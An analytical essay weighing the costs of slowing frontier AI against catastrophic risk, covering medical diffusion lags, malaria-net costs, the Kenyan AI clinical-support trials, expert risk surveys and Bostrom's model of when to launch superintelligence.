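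General-purpose models have so far been used for more routine work in medicine. Demsas cites reports that the drug maker Novo Nordisk has used Claude, Anthropic's model, to help cut the paperwork that clinical trials require. This may matter more to people who are already ill than a major discovery would, because it could speed up drugs already in trials. But companies could keep using existing models for paperwork during most of the pauses under discussion.

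### Which patients lose most

Delay deprives a patient of a cure only if she would have lived to the original date but dies before the new one. Someone with two years to live misses a cure due next year if it comes three years late. If the cure was twenty years away, the delay makes no difference to her, because she would have died before it arrived anyway.

Nobody knows when a cure will arrive. Suppose it has a 2% chance of arriving in any given year, starting now. A year's delay cuts the chance that it comes in time from about 4% to 2% for a patient with two years left, and from 33% to 32% for someone with twenty. On these numbers the charge against safety advocates looks right, since the delay removes half of the dying patient's chance and very little of the healthier person's.

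But the example assumes that a cure could arrive next year. A drug that AI discovers next year would still have to go through trials, and the patient would almost certainly die before they ended unless she managed to join one. Any drug on sale in time to save her is probably in trials already, and slowing frontier AI would do little to delay it. She has a great deal to lose from a slowdown only if AI can shorten the trials, or if a treatment that depends on AI is already close to approval.

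In the high case for lung cancer, the treatment comes into wide use in eleven years. Most of the people who would die because AI came a year late are healthy today. They might be in their sixties now, develop the disease in about a decade, and miss the treatment by a few months. With dementia, a drug can come too late long before the patient dies, because stopping the disease may not restore lost memories. Someone with early memory loss might live another eight years but need the drug within three to preserve most of the life she has now.

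## What delay costs the global poor

In the high case for lung cancer, the treatment comes into wide use in eleven years, but only in countries that can pay for it. A patient in Malawi would wait longer. The time between a treatment or technology reaching rich countries and reaching poor ones is its *diffusion lag*.

The global poor die younger, are ill more often, and have little to live on while they wait for AI's benefits, so people understandably think they would lose most from slower AI. Bostrom counts them among those with reason to want faster AI. But a cure helps them only once it reaches them, and in the past that has taken a long time.

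### How long new medicines take to arrive

HIV drugs are the best-known case. Combination therapy, which made HIV a manageable illness, became available in rich countries in late 1996. Ford, Calmy and Mills write in *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* that it cost about $10,000 per patient a year, and that UN agencies, academics and major donors argued for spending the money on prevention instead. In 2002, according to the United Nations' *Global AIDS treatment drive takes off*, some 4 million people in Africa urgently needed treatment, and roughly 50,000 could get it.

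By then the price was already falling fast. An Indian manufacturer had announced in early 2001 that it could make the drugs for less than a dollar a day, and competition later brought the price down to almost $50 a year. Large-scale treatment in poor countries began in 2003. UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, estimated that 56% of eligible people in sub-Saharan Africa were getting treatment by the end of 2011. Large-scale treatment therefore took about seven years to begin and fifteen to reach just over half of the eligible people in the region.

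*Lost Benefits* estimates that more than 330,000 lives were lost between 2000 and 2005 because South Africa's government was slow to provide antiretroviral drugs. The researchers compared what happened with a programme they thought the country could have run, which would have reached at most 5% of those in need in 2000 and 50% by 2005 (Harvard School of Public Health, 2008). Actual coverage in 2005 was 23%. The estimate therefore covers one country, and only the part of the delay that its government could have avoided.

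Vaccines have often taken longer to reach poor countries. In *Implementing new health interventions in developing countries*, Brooks, Smith and colleagues (2012) looked up when each country first used four vaccines. Five years after regulators in rich countries approved them, no low-income country had started using any of the four. After ten years, an average of 4% of these countries had. These dates are for first use, so most children in those countries would have waited longer.

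Covid-19 vaccines reached poor countries much sooner, but the inequality in the first year was extreme. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the vaccines prevented 8 million deaths in high-income countries that year and 180,000 in low-income ones. If every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its people by the end of 2021, the vaccines would have prevented slightly more than twice as many deaths in low-income countries.

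| Treatment | First use or approval | Arrival in poor countries | Estimated deaths from the wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hepatitis B vaccine | 1982 | In use in 3% of low-income countries after ten years and 10% after fifteen | No estimate here |
| HIV combination therapy | Late 1996 | Large-scale use from 2003; 56% of eligible people in sub-Saharan Africa by the end of 2011 | More than 330,000 in South Africa, 2000–2005 |
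| Covid-19 vaccines | 8 December 2020 | 3.6% of people in low-income countries fully vaccinated a year later, against 68.8% in high-income ones | About 200,000 in low-income countries, compared with meeting the 40% target |

The science behind Covid vaccines already existed, but countries did not fully share the doses. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* estimates that if they had, 1.3 million fewer people would have died worldwide by the end of 2021.

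Poor countries don't always get new vaccines later than rich ones. By 2021, according to *Status of New Vaccine Introduction*, 71% of low-income countries had yet to introduce the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, compared with 12% of high-income countries. But only 25% of low-income countries lacked the vaccine for rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children, compared with 49% of high-income countries. Rotavirus kills far more children in poor countries, and donors helped to pay for the vaccine. Brooks and colleagues found that countries started using a new product at about twice the rate once WHO had first recommended it, although that doesn't prove the recommendation was the cause.

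### What a lag does to a delay

Slowing AI can delay new treatments for the poor by as much as for the rich, even though the poor already wait longer for them. If a drug due in rich countries in 2037 and in poor countries in 2047 comes a year late, both groups lose a year of access to it. People in poor countries lose that year later, and most of those affected there are not the ones who are ill today.

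As with trials, the loss is smaller if something else was already delaying the drug. In poor countries, the cause is often a shortage of clinics that can diagnose the disease or of donors to pay for the drug.

If governments and donors cut the ten-year lag to nine, poor patients would get the drug in 2047 even with the slower AI. A year off the lag helps them as much as a year off the research, and people already know several ways to shorten the lag.

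### Diseases that already have cheap remedies

In low-income countries, seven of the ten leading causes of death are infections or conditions linked to childbirth and poor nutrition, according to WHO. Lower respiratory infections, mainly pneumonia, kill the most people, more than 350,000 a year. Diarrhoeal diseases, malaria, tuberculosis and HIV are also in the top ten. Antibiotics and oxygen treat most pneumonia, and a solution of sugar and salts prevents most deaths from diarrhoea. Bed nets help prevent malaria, and inexpensive drugs treat it. Antibiotics usually cure tuberculosis, though they take months. The HIV drugs are the ones whose price fell to $50.

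WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) gives a UN estimate of 4.9 million deaths before the age of five in 2024, and describes most of them as preventable with proven, low-cost measures and decent health care. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, calculates that 87.5% of child deaths in low- and middle-income countries would be avoided if death rates there matched those in rich countries. That share is the most that present knowledge could prevent, and preventing it would take rich-country hospitals, sewers and incomes as well as cheap pills.

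For many of the poorest people, the obstacle to better health is money and delivery. Frontier AI has improved greatly since 2015, yet the annual fall in child mortality has slowed by more than 60% over that time. In its account of the remaining deaths, WHO mentions conflict, climate shocks, drug resistance and pressure on health budgets.

But invention and delivery are hard to separate, because a better product can be easier to deliver. HIV treatment spread through Africa partly because manufacturers combined several drugs in one pill, which nurses could prescribe in places that had no doctor. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, bed nets stay in good condition for about 18 months, but campaigns to hand them out come 30 to 40 months apart, so many children go unprotected for a year or more. A net that lasted three years would close most of that gap without extra campaigns. If AI could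 help design one, or a single-dose malaria vaccine, delaying AI would matter a great deal to families who have never used it.

### What it would cost to make up for the deaths

Cheap ways to save lives already exist, so we can estimate how much money it would take to save as many lives as a slowdown might lose. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) describes a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the largest grant GiveWell has ever made. Without it, 16 of the country's 26 provinces would probably have had no mass distribution of nets from 2027 to 2029. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent about 67,000 deaths, which comes to about $4,100 per death prevented.

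Other estimates are similar. GiveWell estimates that nets in Ituri, a Congolese province, cost $3,700 per life saved. Its *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* puts the cost of averting a death by giving children preventive medicine during the malaria season at $2,000 to $7,000, depending on the place.

These numbers are more uncertain than their similarity implies. The best guess is that the Congo grant does 16 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's benchmark, but GiveWell's middle range of estimates runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times. If all of that uncertainty were about the number of deaths prevented, the cost per death prevented would be between about $3,200 and $12,200. The table applies these costs to the low and high estimates of the lung cancer deaths caused by a one-year AI delay, and to a round number in between.

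| Deaths to make up for | At $3,200 each | At $4,100 each | At $12,200 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18,000 (lung cancer, low) | $58 million | $74 million | $220 million |
| 100,000 | $320 million | $410 million | $1.2 billion |
| 810,000 (lung cancer, high) | $2.6 billion | $3.3 billion | $9.9 billion |

Even the largest of these sums is less than 2% of 2026 spending on the race to superintelligence, which Javorsky puts at $540 billion.

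The bottom row is less reliable than the others because nets alone couldn't prevent that many deaths in a year. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, according to GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"*. Donors would have to spread the money over several years or over other programmes, such as vaccination and malnutrition treatment, and the cost per life saved would probably rise as they used up the best opportunities. Still, there is room to spend a lot more. GiveWell's *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* sets a goal of granting at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding from 2027 through 2032, and says GiveWell could use additional money in other areas.

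The payment would have to be new money, beyond what GiveWell was going to spend anyway, and it would have to be promised along with the slowdown, for instance through a levy on AI companies. A critic could fairly reply that buying the nets and keeping AI moving would save both groups. Cheap nets also don't make the deaths from delay any less real, and the children under the nets are not the people who would have had the cancer drug. Still, the sum shows that if a slowdown led to more deaths among the poor overall, the people responsible could have prevented that for a small part of what they are spending on AI.

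Lost income would be much more expensive to replace. Suppose AI would eventually raise the income of someone living on $3 a day by 10%. Delaying that gain by a year would cost this person about $110, and a hundred million such people $11 billion, more than any figure in the table. I made up the 10%. The real effect could be much larger, or it could be negative if AI replaces the exported work that some poor countries rely on. But if the optimists are right about growth, income may be most of what the poor would lose.

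### Why AI might spread faster than a drug

Every dose of a vaccine has to be made, shipped and kept cold, but once a company has trained an AI model, it can run the model for a user in Kampala as easily as for one in California. Someone with a phone and an internet connection could use a new model almost as soon as it is released.

Poor countries lack the expertise that a model can supply. Ford and colleagues note that Malawi had one-hundredth as many doctors per person as the United States. Where the nearest expert is a day's journey away, people could turn to a model for long-established knowledge. A health worker could describe a rash and ask what else it might be. A teacher with seventy pupils could use a model to give the slower readers extra practice, and a farmer whose maize leaves have turned yellow could ask whether the cause is disease or a lack of nitrogen.

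People in poorer countries have taken up AI quickly by the standards of medicine. According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), 15.4% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global South used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, little more than three years after ChatGPT's release. The hepatitis B vaccine was in use in 3% of low-income countries ten years after its approval.

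In the Global North, 27.5% of working-age people now use AI, about 12 percentage points more than in the Global South. The gap was about 10 points in the first half of 2025, when the rates were 22.9% in the North and 13.1% in the South, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026). Although the gap has grown, the North's rate has stayed at about 1.8 times the South's.

These averages probably overstate AI use in the poorest countries, because the Global South includes Brazil as well as Burundi. Microsoft doesn't divide its figures by the World Bank's income groups, but Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, find a strong correlation between AI use and GDP across 147 economies. They adjust anonymous usage data from Microsoft's products for the devices people have, which must be hardest where few people own a computer. The measure also doesn't distinguish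 a nurse who consults a model all day from a student who tried one once.

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) lists electricity, data centres, the internet, digital skills and a language that the models handle well as things people need before they can use AI. Lacking most of these is the same kind of obstacle that held up vaccines. In a village without electricity, even a free model is no use, however capable it is. Language is the exception, because better models can remove that obstacle. Microsoft connects the recent rise in AI use in Japan with models that handle Japanese better. Speakers of a language with very little text online may be waiting for a similar improvement.

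### The Kenyan trials

Two studies in Kenya have tested whether AI advice helps in ordinary clinics. Both used AI Consult, which uses an OpenAI model to check a clinician's notes during the visit. The clinics belong to Penda Health, a chain in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who treats people independently but is not a doctor.

Penda and OpenAI ran the first study themselves, covering nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025). With the tool, Penda alone would avoid diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year. The gains depended on fitting the tool into the way clinicians already worked and actively encouraging them to use it.

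The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether fewer errors led to healthier patients. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the AI. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. ReachMD reports that it failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. If the groups were equal in size, that is a difference of about ten patients, which could easily be chance. The clinicians with AI did keep better records and plan treatment better.

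This disappointing result is weaker evidence against AI than it looks. When treatment fails for only one patient in fifty, even a very good tool has few failures to prevent. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting a modest benefit in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients. Two weeks is also a short follow-up. Michigan Public (2026) reported on Njeri, a clinical officer who says she would have missed an infant's heart defect without the tool. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. Had she missed it, the child would have gone home and might well have seemed fine two weeks later.

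The trials provide little evidence about the very poorest places. The World Bank classes Kenya as a lower-middle-income country, and these clinics already had computers, electronic records and trained staff. In a rural district with no clinician, AI advice could help much more, or it could do harm because nobody would be there to catch its mistakes.

### Which benefits need a better model

The Kenyan tool ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. None of the main proposals for slowing AI would take such models away, so clinics, schools and farms could still use them during a pause. If a better reading tutor reaches Malawian schools only in 2035, it will probably be because no one paid for the tablets or trained the teachers, and developing new models faster would not have helped.

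A slowdown could still change the price of using existing models. If a treaty limited chip production, running any model might become more expensive, and the poorest users would be the first to give it up. But companies that stopped their largest training runs would have spare chips to run the models they already had. Developers also use their best models to train small, cheap ones, so those would improve more slowly.

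Other benefits seem to require better models than we have now. To be safe without a trained person checking it, an AI adviser has to be much more reliable than one that checks a clinical officer's notes. The same is true of one that has to understand a farmer speaking a language with few written texts. New vaccines, hardier crops and longer-lasting nets may also depend on better models, though specialised systems might produce some of them. The largest hope, that superintelligence would make the whole world rich, depends almost by definition on more advanced models. It also depends on whether the technology's owners share the proceeds, and the history of HIV drugs suggests that they may need a lot of pressure to do so.

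### When a delay falls on the poor

Delaying frontier AI hurts poor people if they need something that only a better model can provide and would have received it soon after it existed. An expensive cancer drug usually wouldn't reach them that soon, and most uses of AI in clinics and schools today don't require a better model.

A malaria vaccine could meet both. Suppose frontier AI speeds up the search for a vaccine that would prevent half of all malaria deaths, and donors are ready to buy it as soon as regulators approve it. Using the same formula as for lung cancer, with research going 25% faster, a one-year delay to AI would cost

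610,000 × 0.5 × (1 − 1/1.25) = 61,000 lives.

If AI made the research ten times faster, the figure would be about 275,000. More than 70% of malaria deaths are among African children under five, who each lose most of a lifetime, so the claim that the poor lose most would be right in this case. The lower figure is close to the 67,000 deaths that GiveWell expects to prevent in the Congo for $276 million. A government that slowed AI could pay for a second programme of that size in another country where children still sleep without nets.

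## Who is exposed if fast development goes wrong

The children who would miss a malaria vaccine if AI slowed down would also die if faster development ended in extinction. A lasting loss of human control would affect every country too, though some people might fare better under it than others. The sick and the poor therefore face both the harm from delay and the risk from faster development. How much they would lose in a catastrophe depends mostly on their age.

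### Who would lose the most years

According to recent American life tables, a five-year-old can expect to live about 74 more years, a forty-year-old about 40 and an eighty-year-old about 9. The table in this section gives the average years of life lost from a 10% chance of extinction, a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Age now | Years left | Average loss if the danger comes now | Average loss if it comes in ten years |
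| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 74 | 7.4 years | 6.4 years |
| 40 | 40 | 4.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 80 | 9 | 11 months | 2 months |

The eighty-year-old's loss shrinks so quickly because she has only about a 40% chance of reaching ninety, and would then have about four years left. A patient of any age with two years to live loses about ten weeks if the danger comes now, and almost nothing if it is ten years away. So the old and the dying are exposed, but they have much less at stake than children do, which supports Bostrom's view that they have more reason to hurry. The gap would close if medicine lengthened their lives first, since an eighty-year-old with forty good years ahead would have as much to lose as a forty-year-old has today.

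People in poor countries are younger on average, so extinction would take more years of life per person from them, even though their life expectancy is lower. The median African is about 19 and can expect to live roughly 50 more years, while the median European is over 42 and can expect a little under 40.

However, counting expected years of life lost makes a poor child's death a smaller loss than the death of a rich child of the same age, because poverty has already reduced the poor child's life expectancy. The count is useful for seeing who has the most at stake, but it is a bad guide to whose death matters more.

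According to Microsoft's figures, most working-age people were not using generative AI in early 2026, even in rich countries. Some non-users have still benefited, such as the patients of a Kenyan clinician who checks her notes with an AI model. But if AI caused human extinction, a herder with no phone and no clinic would die too, despite having gained nothing from AI.

Experts see a similar mismatch in AI risks generally. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists over three rounds, letting them read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. The panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and governments and developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for reducing the risks. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard, where people take more risk when others will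 bear the damage.

### Catastrophes that would spare some people

Smaller disasters are more likely than extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts gave a median estimate of 62% for the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, gave 70%, and the general public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They less often expected transport accidents or deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

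These disasters would not hurt everyone equally. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, cite a formula from hazard analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

Exposure is whether a hazard, such as a virus or a power cut, reaches a person, and vulnerability is how badly it hurts her if it does. Two neighbours in the same blackout are equally exposed, but the one who depends on an oxygen machine is far more vulnerable.

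Puerto Rico had a blackout like that after Hurricane Maria in 2017, when some homes had no electricity for months. The government at first counted 64 deaths. Researchers at George Washington University later estimated that 2,975 more people than expected had died by the following February. In the poorest municipalities, deaths ran more than 40% above the expected level and were still high when the study period ended. Men over 65 also had a raised risk throughout. The storm did damage that a cyberattack would not, but a long power cut would stop dialysis machines and spoil insulin whatever caused it. The very poorest might escape some of this if their villages have never had electricity, but they could still run out of food or medicine if ports and fuel deliveries stopped.

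An engineered pandemic could kill far more people. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed well under 1% of Americans and about 5% of Indians. In Bombay, low-caste Hindus died at about seven times the rate of Europeans. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the disease killed roughly one in seven infected 85-year-olds, but only about one in ten thousand infected 25-year-olds. Residents of American nursing homes and similar institutions made up less than 1% of the population but about a third of the country's Covid deaths in the first year. Younger populations partly protected poor countries, but those countries waited longest for vaccines.

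An engineered pathogen might not kill mostly older people, as Covid did. The 1918 flu killed many healthy people in their twenties and thirties. Rich countries are more likely to keep the advantage they had during Covid, because they would again have more hospital beds and get any vaccine first.

In wars in poor countries, disease and hunger often kill more people than weapons do. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that the conflict in the Democratic Republic of the Congo caused 5.4 million deaths between 1998 and 2007, though other researchers think that total is much too high. By the committee's estimate, violence caused fewer than a tenth of the deaths, and nearly half of the dead were young children, who mostly died of illnesses such as malaria and diarrhoea. A war between leading AI powers would probably begin far from the Congo, but poor countries could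 still suffer. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, food prices rose around the world. Somalia had been getting about 90% of its wheat from those two countries.

Sudden job loss can kill too. When long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the 1970s and 1980s, their death rate in the following year was 50–100% higher than it would otherwise have been. The economic collapse of 2020 pushed about 70 million more people into extreme poverty. According to the World Bank, government spending fully offset the effect on poverty in rich countries, but only about a quarter of it in poorer ones.

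In 2020 the world produced less, whereas a wave of job losses caused by AI would probably come with higher output, so there would be money to support the people who lost their jobs. But much of that money would be in the United States and China, where the AI companies pay tax, and a call-centre worker in Manila cannot vote in either country.

Saeri and colleagues' panel gave inequality and unemployment a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. For dangerous capabilities in AI systems, the figure was 21.5% without new precautions. These numbers sound worse than they are because the panel's examples of a catastrophe included $100 billion in financial losses, which a single bad hurricane can cause, as well as a million deaths.

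### Who gains from taking the risk

Founders and investors would die in an extinction like everyone else, but they would receive much more of the reward if all went well. Suppose, using invented figures, that racing ahead raises a company's chance of leading the industry from 30% to 60% and the world's chance of extinction from 10% to 11%. A founder who would make $50 billion from leading gains $15 billion on average and takes on an extra 1% chance of dying. For the world, that added risk means about 80 million deaths on average. The founder could find racing ahead attractive even if she ranks her own survival above money in most other situations.

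Refusing the bargain might make little difference, because a rival would take the same risk she turned down. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by AI company employees, describes companies and countries as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, writes that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

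A country that leads in AI may gain military and economic power over the rest, which gives it a reason to race. People in Peru or Bangladesh share the danger but get none of that power, and citizens of the leading countries might not get any either. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a roughly 25% chance that two of them would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly.

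The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2% of the value they created, with most of the rest going to consumers through lower prices and better products. If AI follows that pattern, patients and customers will gain far more than the founders. The pattern might not hold if AI does most of the work, because income that now goes to wages could go to the owners of models and chips. The richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine-tenths of household-owned shares.

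The profits are a reason to have someone without a stake check the founders' estimate of the danger, but they don't prove that the gamble is bad for everyone else.

### How large is the catastrophic risk?

People in the field call a personal estimate of this risk *p(doom)*. Scribner (2026) collects several of these estimates in *Here's how AI could kill us all* and observes that no scientific method can determine the odds. The highest, 99.99%, comes from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, calls any figure a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

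Surveys reduce reliance on the views of famous individuals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that put the question to researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of those invited, 15% took part, or 2,778 people. The survey dates from autumn 2023, before any of today's frontier models existed. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel in May and June 2026. It asked for separate estimates for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it can match or surpass the best humans.

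*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) contains one of the starkest recent estimates. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wants a pause now.

| Who | When | Outcome | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
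| Expert panel, slow progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, at some time before 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2026 | The same | Median 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer (Scribner) | 2026 | "Doom", loosely defined | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei (Scribner) | Undated | A catastrophic outcome | 10–25% |
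| Geoffrey Irving (Irving) | 2026 | Everyone dies | About 50% |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because people are estimating different things. The expert panel's estimate would include a plague that killed a billion people, but Irving's would not. The researchers' estimates could include an AI takeover that left everyone alive, but the panel's would not.

The estimates also depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience answered nearly the same question as the researchers had. The audience's median estimate was between 40% and 60%, and its mean was 50.5%, compared with a mean of 16.2% for the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference to who chose to attend, though the wording and date also differed.

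In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question the researchers had answered. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Kauk thinks the models are probably reproducing published polls, which would make their agreement very weak evidence of the actual risk.

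### What the numbers can bear

Small differences between these estimates mean almost nothing. In the 2023 survey, one group gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment from any future AI advance. Another group gave 10% for the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked the question.

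Forecasters' past accuracy doesn't show whose estimate of the danger from AI to trust. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters and subject experts differed by about a factor of ten on that danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked 38 short-term questions from the tournament and found the two groups about equally accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a gloomier group, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts of AI's scores on tests related to AI research were mostly right. That is a reason to take their views on the speed of AI progress seriously, but it is weak evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

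Still, the expert estimates don't support claims that the risk is negligible or that catastrophe is nearly certain. Even a 2% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity comes to about 16 million deaths on average, and a 10% chance to more than 80 million. Irving says the 50% is imprecise and reflects basic disagreements that he doesn't expect anyone to resolve in time.

The panel's 2% and 10% don't measure the effect of slowing AI down on purpose, because AI in the slow world may have turned out to be harder to build. A government that held back AI when it was easy to build would face other dangers, such as secret projects. Judging a particular slowdown requires an estimate of how much it would lower the risk, and none of these surveys includes one.

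Researchers seem to have become more worried about speed. In 2023, about 35% of those asked preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions and samples differed, so the size of the change is uncertain.

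### The objection from present harms

Jecker and colleagues worry that talk of extinction causes needless alarm in public debate. Nobody can calculate the odds from past cases, as insurers do for car crashes, and the people giving the warnings often work for companies that profit from AI. Meanwhile, the public hears less about the people AI is harming now, many of them from groups that were already disadvantaged. Critics of the 2023 survey made the same complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, pointing to discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

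A survey of AI researchers gives this some support. A team at University College London asked them, "What worries you most about AI?" and received 3,718 answers. Only about 3% named existential risk, according to Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, while 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. But someone who worries most about an everyday harm can still think there is a 5% chance of extinction. In the 2023 survey, 71% said AI worsening economic inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same about dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, so many researchers must have been worried about both.

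A company's conflict of interest could lead it to exaggerate the danger or to play it down. Warnings of extinction make its product sound powerful, but they also invite laws that would delay the product.

Whether concern about catastrophe takes resources from the disadvantaged depends on how people act on it. A donor who gives a million dollars to AI safety research can't spend that money on bed nets. Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan asking why anyone would invest in nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". Srinivasan was criticising effective altruism, but that movement has funded nets as well as AI safety. Jecker and colleagues name GiveWell among the charities that came out of it, and GiveWell's largest grant ever went to nets.

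Laws involve less of a trade-off. If a government required independent tests before release, inspectors could check whether a system shows racial bias as well as whether it helps people make weapons. But a pause in training would do nothing for a woman whom an existing system has wrongly refused a loan, and a legislature that spent a year negotiating the pause might have no time left for her problem.

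However, the objection isn't an argument for developing AI faster. If careless use of AI already hurts disadvantaged people, releasing more powerful systems sooner could hurt more of them. And someone who finds extinction far-fetched still has to consider a pandemic or a long blackout, which would probably kill many of the same people. Jecker and colleagues want people to take extinction seriously alongside present harms, and to ensure that the transition to a world with more AI is fair to disadvantaged groups as it happens.

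## How much risk reduction would repay a year of delay

Suppose a year's delay would cut the chance that superintelligence kills everyone from 20% to 19%. A healthy student would gain from waiting, because she is very unlikely to die within the year. A woman in her late eighties might have a 10% chance of dying in that time, so she would lose from waiting if superintelligence could have cured her. The *break-even risk reduction* is the fall in catastrophic risk needed to make a year's delay worthwhile for a given person or group. Bostrom's timing model contains what we need to calculate it, although he asks the slightly different question of how long people now alive should want to wait.

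### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, medicine conquers ageing, and everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That chance is about 0.07%, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching gives people more years on average if

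(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any x below about 97%.

At a 97% risk, the average of 42 years comes from a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 97% chance of dying today. Hardly anyone would take that bet, and Bostrom does not call the risk acceptable. His later calculations allow for people's dislike of such gambles. He also writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

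The 97% also depends on conquering ageing. If success gave people 60 more years of life instead of 40, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%. The calculation also has only two outcomes, a longer life or immediate death. Bostrom points out that an AI that escaped human control might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate an even higher chance of losing control than of extinction. But someone who dreads living under such an AI would count that outcome as a catastrophe too.

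### Choosing when to launch

To find the best moment to launch, Bostrom uses four quantities:

- m0 is the yearly mortality hazard before the launch. For someone with 40 years left, it is 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m1 is the hazard after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- p0 is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work lowers that chance. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

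After a wait of t years, the launch risk is p0 × e^(−rt). A risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year is 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. The number of years a person can expect to live is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt)) / m1.

The first part is the life she can expect before the launch. The second multiplies her chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years she would then have. E(t) is largest at

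t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

The table applies this formula to three people, with a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year. The last row repeats the middle case with a much smaller reward.

| Years left now | Years left after success | Best wait | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 1,400 | 4.0 years | 13% |
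| 40 | 1,400 | 0.7 years | 19% |
| 10 | 1,400 | None | 20% |
| 40 | 60 | 10.8 years | 6% |

A person with ten years left to live should want the launch at once, while someone with sixty can wait for better odds. The size of the reward matters even more than this difference in remaining years. Someone who expects AI to add twenty years of life should wait more than a decade longer than someone who expects it to add over a thousand. Most of that gap comes from rewards between 20 and 200 years, since the best wait is already down to 2.5 years when the reward is 200.

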